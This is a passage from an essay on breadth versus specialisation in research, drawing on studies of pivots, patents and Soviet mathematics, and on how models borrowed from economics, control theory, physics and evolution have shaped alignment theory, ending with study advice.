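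This can be consistent with the success of expeditions because the two studies measure distance differently. Shi and Evans compare a researcher's background with the journal that publishes the new paper, while the pivot score compares the literature the researcher uses now with the literature they used before. A physicist who publishes in a biology journal while still drawing mainly on physics has made a long expedition but a fairly small pivot. A physicist who retrains as a biologist and cites only biology has made a large pivot, and has given up the advantage over biologists that the first physicist still has.

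That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the studies also cover different periods and use different comparisons. But the explanation fits another finding from the pivot study, that people who make large moves engage less with the established combinations of knowledge in their new area. Their papers therefore tend to lack the conventional core that Uzzi and colleagues found in successful work.

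In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous referee praises the paper's data but thinks it pays too little attention to the benefits of pivoting. The referee also suggests that the timing of rewards could explain part of the penalty, since a researcher who changes field may produce a weak first paper and a much better fifth one. Fields also differ in how much they cite. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* describes a study of Dutch physicists by Rinia, van Leeuwen and van Raan, who found that interdisciplinary programmes had less impact than those at the core of physics. The gap narrowed when they used relative measures of impact.

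The penalty is a reason for somebody entering alignment theory to keep using what they already know. It is a weaker argument against studying widely before choosing a field, since a student has little past work to move away from.

### Why inventors have become more specialised

The pivot penalty may have grown because newcomers to a field have more to learn before they can contribute. Benjamin Jones had already argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008) that reaching the frontier of a field gets harder as knowledge accumulates. People can respond by studying for longer, learning a narrower area, or both.

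In Jones's model, the amount that inventors must learn is *b* × *D*. Here *b* is the breadth of their expertise and *D* is the depth of the field, meaning how much knowledge lies between a beginner and the frontier. If they can learn a fixed amount *K* before starting work, then

*b* = *K* / *D*

and when the depth doubles, they can afford only half the breadth. Studying longer raises *K* but leaves fewer years for inventing.

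Jones tested the idea on American patents from 1975 to 1999. He couldn't directly observe what inventors knew, so he checked whether people who had patented alone had their next patent in a different one of 414 technical classes. The chance of switching fell by about 6 percent per decade. Among inventors whose birth dates he could find, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33.

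Jones also compared fields within the same period, estimating each field's depth by counting the patents that a new patent cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Inventors in deeper fields switched fields less often but, surprisingly, weren't much older when they started. The average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of 36 categories. Inventors in deeper fields seem to cope mostly by learning a narrower area rather than by spending longer in education.

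These figures describe what inventors do, not what would make them most successful. An inventor may stay in one technical class because of their employer rather than a lack of knowledge, and the switching figures cover only solo inventors who patented again within three years. The inventors with known ages weren't a random sample. But the trends appear in most kinds of technology, so they probably aren't due to a few unusual industries.

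The model also implies that breadth should be easier to acquire when *D* is small, because a theorist can reach the frontier and still have years left to study other subjects. Alignment theory may be such a field, since it has few settled results and TsviBT tells newcomers not to read much of its literature. But the source fields themselves take a long time to learn well. A first course in physics is fairly quick, while learning enough to know when an approximation will fail takes much longer. The burden of knowledge is therefore a weaker objection to learning many fields shallowly than to learning many of them well.

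### What happened when Soviet mathematics opened up

The best direct comparison of specialists and generalists comes from the collapse of the Soviet Union. Soviet mathematicians were very strong in some areas, but their government had restricted travel, foreign publication and contact with colleagues abroad. After the collapse, a large amount of new mathematics suddenly became available elsewhere. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then asked a Soviet mathematician, who told him that people in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems.

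Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019), in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, used this event to compare researchers in areas that changed a lot with researchers in areas that changed less. They followed 6,358 mathematicians from outside the Soviet Union between 1980 and 2000. To measure breadth, they divided theoretical mathematics into 33 subfields and calculated

breadth = 1 − √(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*₃₃²)

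where each *s* is the share of a person's papers from before the collapse that belong to one subfield. Someone who published in only one subfield scores 0 and counts as a specialist. Someone who divided their papers equally between two scores 1 − √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.29, which was just enough to count as a generalist. The broadest person in the sample scored 0.531, equivalent to an even split among four or five subfields.

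The researchers measured output by counting each paper once and adding one for every citation it later received. They controlled for the year and for fixed differences between individuals, such as ability. In areas less affected by Soviet work, which they call slow-paced, specialists' output after 1989 fell by 22 percent relative to generalists'. In the most affected areas, specialists' output rose relative to generalists'. The table combines their estimates, with the change for generalists in slow-paced areas set to 100.

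| | Slow-paced areas | Fast-paced areas |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 100 | 63 |
| Specialists | 78 | 90 |

*(Calculated from the percentage changes that Teodoridis and colleagues report. The figures compare changes since before 1989, not total output.)*

Specialists in a fast-moving area can understand new results quickly and see which gaps they fill, while generalists have to keep up with several areas at once. In a slow-moving area, specialists may use up the good combinations of familiar ideas, and someone who can bring in an idea from elsewhere has the advantage. Teodoridis and colleagues found similar results for the number of very highly cited papers, so the specialists in fast-moving areas weren't simply publishing more.

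The results also held in Japan, where there is no record of Soviet mathematicians immigrating, so competition with immigrants for jobs probably doesn't explain them. It is harder to explain why specialists in the slow areas fell behind after 1989, since relatively little had changed there. Perhaps generalists carried some of the newly available Soviet methods into those areas. If so, part of generalists' apparent advantage in slow fields comes from being near a fast field they can borrow from.

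Breadth in this study also means something much narrower than it does for Wentworth. A mathematician who works in both geometry and algebra counts as a generalist, even without knowing any physics or economics. Everyone in the sample had published at least four papers before the collapse, so the generalists had all done successful research in their fields. The results can't show whether a first exposure to each of twenty subjects would have helped.

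### Which kind of field alignment theory is

Experimental work on current AI models seems to be a fast-paced field. New models, methods and results keep arriving, and the interpretability mentor warned that a line of research may be popular for only about a year. Someone who follows a narrow area closely can use a new technique while a generalist is still finding out about it. The Soviet results support the usual advice to specialise early in this kind of work and occasionally borrow a method from another field.

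Theoretical work on goals and agency seems slower than experimental work. Relatively few people do it, and Wentworth is still looking for basic laws years after he started. A researcher who uses only the field's existing concepts may soon run out of promising ways to combine them, so an idea from statistical mechanics or economics could be more useful there than in a busy experimental area. But alignment theory differs from even the slow areas of mathematics, which have agreed definitions and ways to check a proof. It may be slow because nobody has found the right concepts, in which case there may be little existing theory to combine with a borrowed idea.

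Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur* argues that outsiders are often better at creating new models of how the world works, because they are less attached to existing ones, while insiders are better at working out a model's details. If alignment theory needs new models most, it should welcome outsiders. But this is an argument about science in general rather than a measurement, and an outsider to alignment can still be a lifelong specialist in another field.

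Citation studies are also least reliable for work like alignment theory. Uzzi and colleagues counted citations over eight years, but a new way of thinking about minds might take longer to become useful. It might also attract many citations and turn out to be wrong. Prizes may be biased against work that crosses disciplines. Shi and Evans found that Nobel-winning papers in medicine had surprising subject matter but drew on less surprising combinations of journals than average. They suggest that prize committees undervalue interdisciplinary work, though the committees might instead be better than citation counts at recognising what lasts.

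Untried combinations may also run out more slowly than the spread of AI tools would suggest. FQxI's *Risky Business* reports on a study of 41 million papers that Evans and other colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2026. Scientists who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the tools favoured established fields over new ideas. If that continues, a theorist with an unusual background could still find connections that nobody has tried. The studies of outsiders suggest that this theorist should know at least one distant field well and learn enough about alignment to see which problems that field could help with.

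## What borrowed models have contributed to alignment theory

Alignment theory is too small and young to study with the statistics that economists compile on papers and patents, but anyone can examine its borrowed models one at a time. Four of the best known come from economics, control theory, physics and evolutionary biology. The people who borrowed them varied widely in how well they knew the source fields. One had learned economics partly by trying to beat the financial markets, while another had written his doctoral thesis on the theory he applied to neural networks.

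### A market as a committee

Wentworth's interest in economics began with two ideas that seemed to fit together. Economists think large financial markets leave almost no easy profits. Coherence theorems, from decision theory, state roughly that a system either acts as if it were maximising a utility function (a numerical score for every outcome) or wastes resources in a way that others can exploit. A market that nobody can exploit should therefore have a utility function. Wentworth told Filan that he looked for one because it would make markets much simpler to reason about, but he eventually came across a result showing that even an ideal market has none.

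A market can lack a utility function because wealth moves between its traders. Suppose one trader always keeps 80 percent of her wealth in Apple shares and 20 percent in Google, another does the reverse, and together they own 150 shares of each company. If they are equally rich, half of all the money is in Apple, and one Apple share trades for one Google share. If earlier trades have left the first trader with seven-ninths of the wealth, two-thirds of the money is in Apple, and one Apple share trades for two Google shares. The market as a whole holds the same shares in both cases, so no utility function of those holdings can give both prices.

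Wentworth set himself the exercise of applying a familiar theorem to something quite unlike its usual subjects. In *Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand*, he says this led directly to *Why Subagents?* (2019). That post generalises from markets to any system whose preferences depend on how it reached its present state, and argues that such a system behaves like a committee of utility maximisers, each with a veto.

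A committee of two people sharing a pizza shows how this works. The utilities below come from a later post by Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The committee accepts a swap only if it leaves neither member worse off. David and John will both swap mushroom for pepperoni. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes the reverse, so the committee keeps whichever it has. The same happens with anchovy and pepperoni. The committee's preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. If it were indifferent, it would swap back and forth.

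No utility function can describe the committee's preferences. If the lack of a preference between two toppings meant they had equal utility, mushroom would have the same utility as anchovy, and anchovy the same as pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utility, but the committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom.

Yet nobody can exploit the committee by charging it a small fee for each of several swaps that end with the original pizza. Every swap the committee accepts raises the total in the last column, so it can never get back to the pizza it started with. But the total isn't a utility function for the committee, because David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni even though pepperoni has the higher total. Wentworth showed that a finite committee can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as those preferences don't run in a circle.

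Borrowed models have given alignment theorists a new way to picture an agent. Wentworth suggested that people might be better described as several negotiating subagents than as single maximisers. The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proposed using incomplete preferences to build an AI that would let people shut it down, since an agent with no preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to move from one to the other.

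Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that the committee still passes up benefits. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Wentworth's character says that competition stops others from draining a market but creates no similar pressure against path-dependence. Soares's character answers that path-dependent systems miss gains they could have had without giving anything up. By 2023 Wentworth agreed, and in *Why Not Subagents?* he and Lorell explained that a committee's members can do better by signing a contract.

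Suppose the pizza starts as mushroom on one night in three, and someone then offers to swap it for anchovy. On the other nights it starts as anchovy, and someone offers to swap it for pepperoni. Without a contract, the committee refuses every offer. Now suppose John gives up his veto on the first swap, and David agrees to give up his veto on the second if a coin lands heads.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
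|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| Contract | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

*(The frequencies of the offers are made up.)*

They eat anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni has replaced mushroom, so both gain on average. The coin matters because anchovy nights are twice as common, so David would lose more anchovy than he gained if he always gave up his veto. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a committee will keep signing such contracts until it acts like a single utility maximiser. They acknowledge several weak points. For instance, members who disagree about which offers are likely might not find a contract that suits them all, and it is odd for members to ignore the future while trading but think about it when signing.

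Petersen (2023) then corrected this correction in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proving that an agent can keep incomplete preferences without missing sure gains, provided it compares whole plans instead of single swaps. Suppose a committee has a mushroom pizza and knows it can swap to anchovy and then to pepperoni. Both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the committee won't end up with mushroom. It may end up with either anchovy or pepperoni, because neither beats the other. Petersen compares this to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred that option all along. So the earlier 2023 argument works for a committee that judges swaps one at a time and can make binding contracts, but planning ahead removes much of the pressure to complete its preferences.

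Wentworth knew enough economics to find an interesting problem but not enough to avoid the mistake. His 2019 model had traders exchanging goods directly, without contracts, although contracts about future events are a standard part of economic theory. An economist might have asked about them immediately. Two readers who searched the economics literature found no general proof that markets lack a utility function. One of them was fairly sure that economists use "representative agent" for a different idea, that the market as a whole resembles a typical person in it. Still, no economist had told alignment researchers about the puzzle, and the puzzle led to several years of useful argument about what a rational agent must be like.

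### What a good regulator has to know

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that anything that controls a system as well and as simply as possible must be a model of that system. They worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, and hoped to give brain science a theoretical basis. Their theorem would imply that the brain, if it is a good regulator, must model its surroundings.

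Let *S* be the state of the system, *R* the regulator's action and *Z* the outcome, which *S* and *R* together determine. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome,

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*)

which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more varied. They proved that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy always takes the same action in the same state, so that *R* is a function of *S*.

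To see why, suppose a regulator sometimes produces outcome 1 and sometimes outcome 2 in the same state, and that overall the two outcomes occur 60 and 40 percent of the time. If it always produced outcome 1 in that state, the split might become 70 to 30. The entropy would then fall from 0.97 to 0.88 bits, so the original regulator wasn't the best possible. A regulator that achieves the minimum entropy must produce a single outcome from each state, and if two actions both lead to that outcome, the simplest regulator uses only one of them.

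This is much less than most people would expect from the title. If *Z* = *S* × *R*, a regulator that always chooses *R* = 0 gets the same outcome every time. Its action doesn't depend on the state of the system, but a constant is still a function of *S*, so the regulator counts as a model. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that it might seem possible to make almost any such claim true "simply by adjusting the definitions", but thought their definition picked out a case worth stating.

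Wentworth was harsher in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), writing that the theorem's original paper might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" in mathematics. He noticed that the proof also lets the regulator see the system's state, *S*, directly, so the regulator has nothing to work out. A regulator that simply copied *S* would count as a model too. Researchers had cited the original paper more than 1,700 times by the time a 2024 post, *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, explained in plain language what it proves.

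Wentworth first gave the regulator evidence about the system's state instead of perfect knowledge of it, and had it maximize expected utility instead of minimizing entropy. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it had calculated the probability of each state from the evidence and used only those probabilities. But it doesn't have to calculate them internally, so he added a memory to get a model inside the regulator.

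For example, suppose someone looks at the sky in the morning, leaves herself a note, and in the evening has to decide whether to bet on rain the next day. If she knows she will get even odds, she only needs to write down whether rain is more likely than not. If the odds could be anything, the shortest note that always lets her bet as well as possible is the probability of rain, because one bet might depend on whether it is 25 or 35 percent and another on whether it is 60 or 65.

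In Wentworth's version, *X* is the early evidence (the sky), *M* is what the regulator stores (the note), and later information determines which decision it faces. He proved that *M* must then contain exactly *P*(*S* | *X*), the probability of each state given the evidence, though it can encode this in any form. The result has four conditions:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
- Information arrives in stages, so that it has to store something.
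- It stores as little as possible.
- Whenever two pieces of evidence imply different probabilities, it might later face a decision for which the difference matters.

The second and third conditions form a bottleneck that forces the regulator to keep a model. Wentworth took the idea of a bottleneck partly from earlier alignment work on how training can produce a system that does its own optimising. He left open whether his treatment of imperfect knowledge would also work for entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a post from January 2025, proved a version that works for entropy.

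Other researchers doubt that control always requires a model in any ordinary sense. Artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in simple simulated or robotic systems, has many examples of agents that perform tasks without any apparent model. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can still interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having a model. A model that depends partly on interpretation is less useful to someone who wants to find it inside a neural network.

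### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

The strongest result of this kind so far comes from machine learning. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can watch how a sufficiently capable agent pursues different goals can work out a world model, meaning the probability that each action in each state of the agent's environment leads to each possible next state.

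The method gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot is familiar with a door that opens 30 percent of the time when pushed. We give it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can press button A and then try to have the door open at most *k* times in the next ten pushes, or press button B and try to have the door open more than *k* times.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Better button |
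|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | B |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | B |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | A |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | A |

A robot that chooses well switches from B to A when *k* rises from 2 to 3, so the door must open about 30 percent of the time. We learn this without looking inside the robot or pushing the door. Repeating the process for every state and action gives a complete model of the environment.

The robot need not be perfect. Let *P* be the true probability, and let *n* be the greatest number of steps in a goal that the agent can handle. Suppose that for every such goal its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

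√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ]

With *δ* = 0.1, *n* = 101 and *P* = 0.5, this is about 0.075. Making *n* a hundred times larger reduces it to about 0.0075. But for a rare event with *P* = 0.01, the error of the agent with *n* = 101 could be 0.015, larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore be good at long tasks and still know little about rare events, which is a worry for anyone who hopes to use its world model to prevent accidents.

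They tested the method on a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, retraining the agent ten times with different experience. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. They also found that, as an exception, an agent that is perfect at goals concerning only the immediate result of its next action need not have a world model that anyone could recover from its choices. Wentworth's result similarly depends on variety, because the regulator has to prepare for many possible decisions.

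*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything. The proof for random agents requires *δ* to be below one half, since an agent that tossed a coin between the buttons could otherwise meet the standard without revealing anything. Cifuentes points out that, strangely, when states are hidden, an agent that sees nothing can still do as well as possible by pressing the right button and then moving at random until the door has had its ten pushes. It needs to know the odds, but it can achieve the goal without finding out that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it wouldn't need to know the hidden world, and a penalty for taking too long might also break the proof.

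Richens and colleagues cite Wentworth's essay when they explain what is wrong with the 1970 good regulator theorem, but their own proof instead uses the standard mathematics of their specialty, reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error. Wentworth's contribution was to read a famous proof closely enough to see that it didn't support its title. That took some skill, since noticing that the theorem seemed relevant to AI would only have led him to repeat the claim in the title. The new theorem proves that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses that model to plan.

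### The shape of belief in a transformer

Computational mechanics, a branch of physics, studies how much of a system's past an observer must remember to predict its future as well as possible. In 2024, alignment researchers used it to make an unusually exact prediction about the inside of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.

Suppose a hidden machine is always in one of three states, A, B or C. At each step it stays where it is with probability 0.8 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.1 each. It then prints a letter, which matches its state 80 percent of the time and is each of the other two letters 10 percent of the time. An observer sees only the letters. Someone who starts with no idea of the state and then sees an "a" should give A, B and C probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Before the next letter the machine may move, which changes these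 to 0.66, 0.17 and 0.17. If the observer then sees a "b", each probability has to be multiplied by the chance of printing "b" in that state:

0.66 × 0.1 = 0.066,  0.17 × 0.8 = 0.136,  0.17 × 0.1 = 0.017

Dividing by their sum, 0.219, gives 0.30, 0.62 and 0.08. A second "a" would have given 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03 instead.

These three numbers are the observer's belief state. They always add up to one, so we can plot them as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about A, B and C. Each letter moves every point in the triangle to a smaller region near one corner. Two letters give nine still smaller regions, three letters give 27, and so on. For some machines, the points an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales.

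In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer only to predict the next symbol produced by a machine of this type called Mess3. Its training data did not include the hidden states. They then recorded the numbers in the transformer's residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer, at every position in every input. They looked for a two-dimensional plane in these numbers that matched the triangle of beliefs. The points in that plane closely resembled the predicted fractal, and the match was closer when the transformer's predictions were better.

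The experiment is persuasive because the theory specified an intricate shape in advance. If the researchers had looked for a trace of the hidden states without knowing its expected form, they could have mistaken many patterns for success. But Mess3 has only three hidden states, and its designers know all of them. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind English, so researchers can't yet draw the shape that a full-sized language model should contain.

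A later paper, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), examined how the network builds the shape. It found that partway through a layer, after the attention step that combines information from earlier symbols, the points form a different fractal, which the original theory hadn't predicted. The belief calculation above goes through the symbols one at a time, and each result depends on the last. Attention instead adds up contributions from all the earlier symbols at once and gives less weight to those further back. That sum can only approximate the right beliefs, and the later part of the network brings the points into line with the theory. Explaining this required understanding both the theory of ideal prediction and the parts of a transformer.

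Paul Riechers, one of the researchers on the 2024 paper, had done his doctorate in computational mechanics with James Crutchfield, who helped found the field. Adam Shai had trained as a neuroscientist. Together they knew a theory that almost no alignment researcher was familiar with, and had the experience to apply it to a network of units. This fits the finding that outsiders do well when they bring tools from a field they know thoroughly.

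Wentworth's regulator also has to store the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the evidence so far. The similarity comes from the two fields' shared history. Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* reinterprets Conant and Ashby's article using computational mechanics. Somebody with only a passing knowledge of both fields could have noticed the similarity, and Wentworth had argued for the general principle three years before the experiment. But predicting the fractal from that principle also required knowing how to calculate its shape for a particular machine.

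### Evolution as a model of training

Natural selection produced human intelligence, so alignment theorists have long used it as a model of how training might produce a powerful AI. In the best-known version of the argument, from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet it produced a species whose members mostly don't try to leave as many as they can. People use contraception and enjoy sweeteners that contain no energy. Similarly, developers might train an AI for one purpose and get a system with a different goal, and they might not notice until the system has options it lacked in training.

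Soares added a second argument in 2022. Human abilities spread quickly from hunting and gathering to physics and space travel, but whatever had kept human behaviour in line with genetic fitness did not spread with them. He expects AI systems to take a similar "sharp left turn", in which their abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but their good behaviour does not.

Neither of them trained as an evolutionary biologist, although Yudkowsky had read enough to write a long series of essays on the subject in 2007. Most of the dispute is about which part of evolution corresponds to which part of machine learning, not about the facts of evolution.

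Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, made this objection in an April 2023 essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. A genome specifies how to build a brain that learns from experience. It doesn't contain what a person knows or wants the way a network's weights contain what the network has learned. The table compares the usual reading with Pope's.

| Biology | Usual reading | Pope's reading |
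|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training | A slow search for a good training method |
| Genome | The network's weights | The network's design, learning rule and rewards |
| Learning in childhood | Behaviour after release | Training |
| Connections between brain cells | No clear counterpart | The network's weights |

A rough calculation supports Pope. The human genome has about three billion letters, each holding at most two bits, so it holds at most about six billion bits. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections, or more than 15,000 for every bit. The genome can't set them individually, so most of the detail has to come from learning and the way the brain grows.

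On Pope's reading of the sweetener example, nobody alive today was trained in the ancestral environment. A modern child learns to like ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding. Ancestral and modern people are therefore better compared to two networks that learned from different data, so their different preferences are unsurprising. The usual reading is instead that selection trained people in one environment and they misbehaved in another. Developers also choose the data and rewards directly and can change them when they see a bad result, whereas selection could change only genes, over generations.

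Pope also explains the sudden growth in human abilities differently. Each person learns an enormous amount, but for most of history nearly all of it died with them. Once language and culture let people pass on more of what they learned, knowledge accumulated and abilities grew far faster than genes could change. An AI already keeps what it learns from one training step to the next, so it can't make a similar jump by retaining more of it.

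Defenders of the analogy can accept Pope's table and still worry. In a January 2025 review of the dispute, the researcher Steven Byrnes argued that much depends on whether an AI goes on learning by itself, as people and societies do. Pope's argument is strongest for a system whose weights stay fixed after developers have trained and tested it. If a system keeps making discoveries and building on them without supervision, its situation looks more like human culture, and tests done before release are a weaker guide to what it will become. Yudkowsky and Soares kept the comparison with evolution in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

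Natural selection is still an existence proof that a process can favour one result for a very long time and produce minds that pursue others. This is a good reason to check what an AI wants instead of assuming that it wants what its developers rewarded. But we can't use the analogy to estimate how likely the problem is, because that depends on details in which evolution and AI training differ. People who cite the analogy as evidence that training will almost certainly fail are overstating what it shows.

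Wentworth has drawn a weaker claim from evolution than the sharp left turn, but researchers can test it by looking inside a network. He told Filan that there should be general principles about what any selection process produces, whether it is natural selection or gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. Living things are strikingly modular, meaning that most interactions happen within their parts rather than between them, and Filan's own research had found something similar in neural networks. Wentworth thought the usual measures of modularity were crude because they count connections, when what matters is how information flows between the parts.

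### Checking a borrowed model

The evolution dispute would have gone faster if everyone had begun with a table like the one above. Anyone who borrows a model can start by writing down what each part of it stands for in the new problem, which spells out the matching of relations that Gentner describes. An empty row is a warning that the analogy may leave out something important. In the usual reading of evolution, nothing stood for the connections in the brain, although they hold most of what a person has learned.

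It also helps to write down what the model assumes, including assumptions that seem obvious. In Wentworth's first committee model, traders could swap goods but not sign contracts. Conant and Ashby's regulator could observe the system's full state. Both results looked far more general than they were, until someone checked what the proofs used. Changing each assumption in turn can show whether the conclusion depends on it.

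Finally, the borrower should derive a consequence that could turn out to be false. Shai and colleagues predicted a fractal, and the transformer could easily have contained some other shape. The idea that people are made of subagents is much harder to test. Critics of the 2019 post pointed out that if a committee can represent almost any behaviour, we learn little about what is inside a system by calling it a committee. Wentworth replied that having no cycles is a real restriction on a system's preferences. He compared it to the way moving an electron between two points in an electric field takes the same energy by every route, and noted that most mathematically possible fields lack this property. He is right about the restriction, but it applies to the behaviour of the whole system and doesn't show whether the subagents exist.

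The three checks can dispose of a tempting model in minutes. Suppose a theorist thinks of an AI's refusal to help with dangerous requests as a marble in a bowl, so that small amounts of extra training should push it away only temporarily. The correspondences look reasonable at first:

- The marble's position *x* is how far the refusal rate has moved from normal.
- A push is a short burst of training on examples where the AI complies.
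- The slope *k* is whatever brings the refusal rate back.

The model fails at the third line. In the equation *c* · d*x*/d*t* = *F* − *kx*, the marble returns because *k* is greater than zero. Once training stops, nothing adjusts the network's weights, so *k* and *F* are both zero and *x* stays wherever the push left it. If a developer keeps training the system on good refusals, that training might make *k* positive, and the bowl could then be a useful model. The theorist can also test this in a small experiment by giving the system a short burst of bad training, continuing with ordinary safety training, and measuring whether refusals recover.

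To see this, the theorist has to remember why the marble comes back, so checking a possible match takes more knowledge than noticing one. A theorist can look up some of that knowledge after noticing the match, as Wentworth recommends. But a summary would probably leave out the assumptions that caused trouble in economics and control theory.

### Breadth and depth in the four cases

In each of these cases, an idea from outside machine learning gave alignment researchers a question they might not otherwise have asked. The market puzzle supports Wentworth's advice most clearly, because he found it by deliberately applying a familiar theorem to an unfamiliar subject, but it also needed the most repair. The transformer experiment needed the least repair, and it came from people who had spent years on the source theory. The theorem about world models came from specialists in the target field who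 knew of an old idea from control theory and replaced its proof.

Broad researchers may be better at starting a line of work and specialists at making it precise, but four cases can't establish that. These cases are well known because people found them interesting, and they leave out failures, as do the studies of published papers. Sometimes the same person also did both. Wentworth drew on broad reading to connect markets with coherence theorems, but he also went through Conant and Ashby's proof line by line.

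Ideas from distant fields can help alignment researchers. The prediction of a fractal inside a transformer, for example, came from physics and turned out to be right. But noticing a resemblance and looking up the details later isn't enough, because the details that mattered most were often ones that the borrowers didn't know to look for. In the committee and evolution cases, critics within alignment found the problem, four years after the original post in the first case and much later in the second. A theorist who borrows widely may therefore depend on colleagues who know enough to object.

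## How to build the library and practise using it

Wentworth's advice on building a library of models is spread across two essays from 2021 and the notes from a training programme he ran the following summer. He suggests collecting unsolved problems, choosing fields that help describe something you can't yet describe, studying each only as far as you need, and practising until you can recognise its models in unfamiliar settings.

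### Keep a list of unsolved problems

The first step is to keep 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and try each new technique on one or more of them. Wentworth's list used to include fusion power, ageing, beating the financial markets, time travel, building a flying broomstick and genetically engineering a dragon. He writes in *Specializing in Problems We Don’t Understand* that he chose most of his college courses because they seemed likely to help with at least one of these, and usually more than one.

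Other people recommended the habit long before he did. In *Ten Lessons I Wish I Had Been Taught* (1997), the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota attributes it to the physicist Richard Feynman, who supposedly advised people to keep a dozen favourite problems in mind and test every new trick against each of them. Occasionally a trick works, and other people think its user must be a genius. Rota doesn't say where he heard this, so it is weak evidence of how Feynman worked. In *You and Your Research*, a 1986 talk, Richard Hamming (2008) also said that most great scientists have 10 to 20 important problems they are looking for a way to attack. He had spent decades watching and questioning scientists at Los Alamos and Bell Labs, but he didn't report how many unsuccessful ones kept similar lists. He also knew Feynman at Los Alamos, so the two accounts may partly describe the same person.

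Hamming and Wentworth would choose different problems. Hamming didn't count time travel as important, however valuable it might be, because nobody had a reasonable way to attack it. His rule makes sense for someone who wants to solve the problems on the list. Wentworth also wanted practice at using unfamiliar tools, and even trying to design a flying broomstick involves thinking about lift, power and weight. A beginner could keep ten problems for practice and five where progress seems possible.

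It helps to write down what would count as progress on each problem. "Understand agency" is so vague that almost any model seems to fit. "Tell from a network's weights whether it will pursue the same goal in a new setting" is extremely hard, but a theorist can explain why a particular model doesn't help with it. The problems are probably too vague if every new model seems to help with all of them, and they may be too similar to one another if no model ever fits.

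Rota's observation about Paul Erdős and David Hilbert also counts against collecting models for their own sake. An older number theorist once complained that all of Erdős's work came down to a few tricks. When Rota read Hilbert's papers on invariant theory, he found that Hilbert had relied on a few tricks too. Erdős and Hilbert knew their tricks extremely well and used them on many problems. A student who has learned forty models and tried none of them on the list should probably stop adding more.

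### Find out what you can't model

A student can choose a field by listing twenty things they have noticed recently and trying to say which quantities change in each and what determines them. The list might include a traffic jam that drifts backwards although every car moves forwards, a shower that swings between scalding and freezing, a used-car seller who knows more than the buyer, and a weather forecast that is reliable three days ahead but useless three weeks ahead.

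Someone who can't begin to model the traffic jam would benefit from studying partial differential equations, which describe quantities that vary over both space and time. The shower is a problem for control theory, the car sale for game theory, and the forecast for dynamical systems. This exercise tests Wentworth's rule about being able to model anything. The student only needs to know how to set up each problem, not how to solve it.

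At this step, the student mainly chooses between a field that fills a gap and one that improves something they can already do. A field that fills a gap usually adds more to the library, especially if it differs a lot from the fields already there. A student has probably chosen badly if they like a subject because it sounds very general but can't name a problem on their list that it might help with.

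Wentworth's *Study Guide* has several tips for covering a lot of material. He recommends lectures from other universities, because the best are much better than the typical ones. He used to work through a book or a set of lectures before taking a course on the same subject, so that the course was his second exposure to it. He has also sat in on half a dozen courses at universities he had no connection to, by walking in on the first day, and he often skipped prerequisites. He warns that this isn't advice for students who already struggle with a normal workload.

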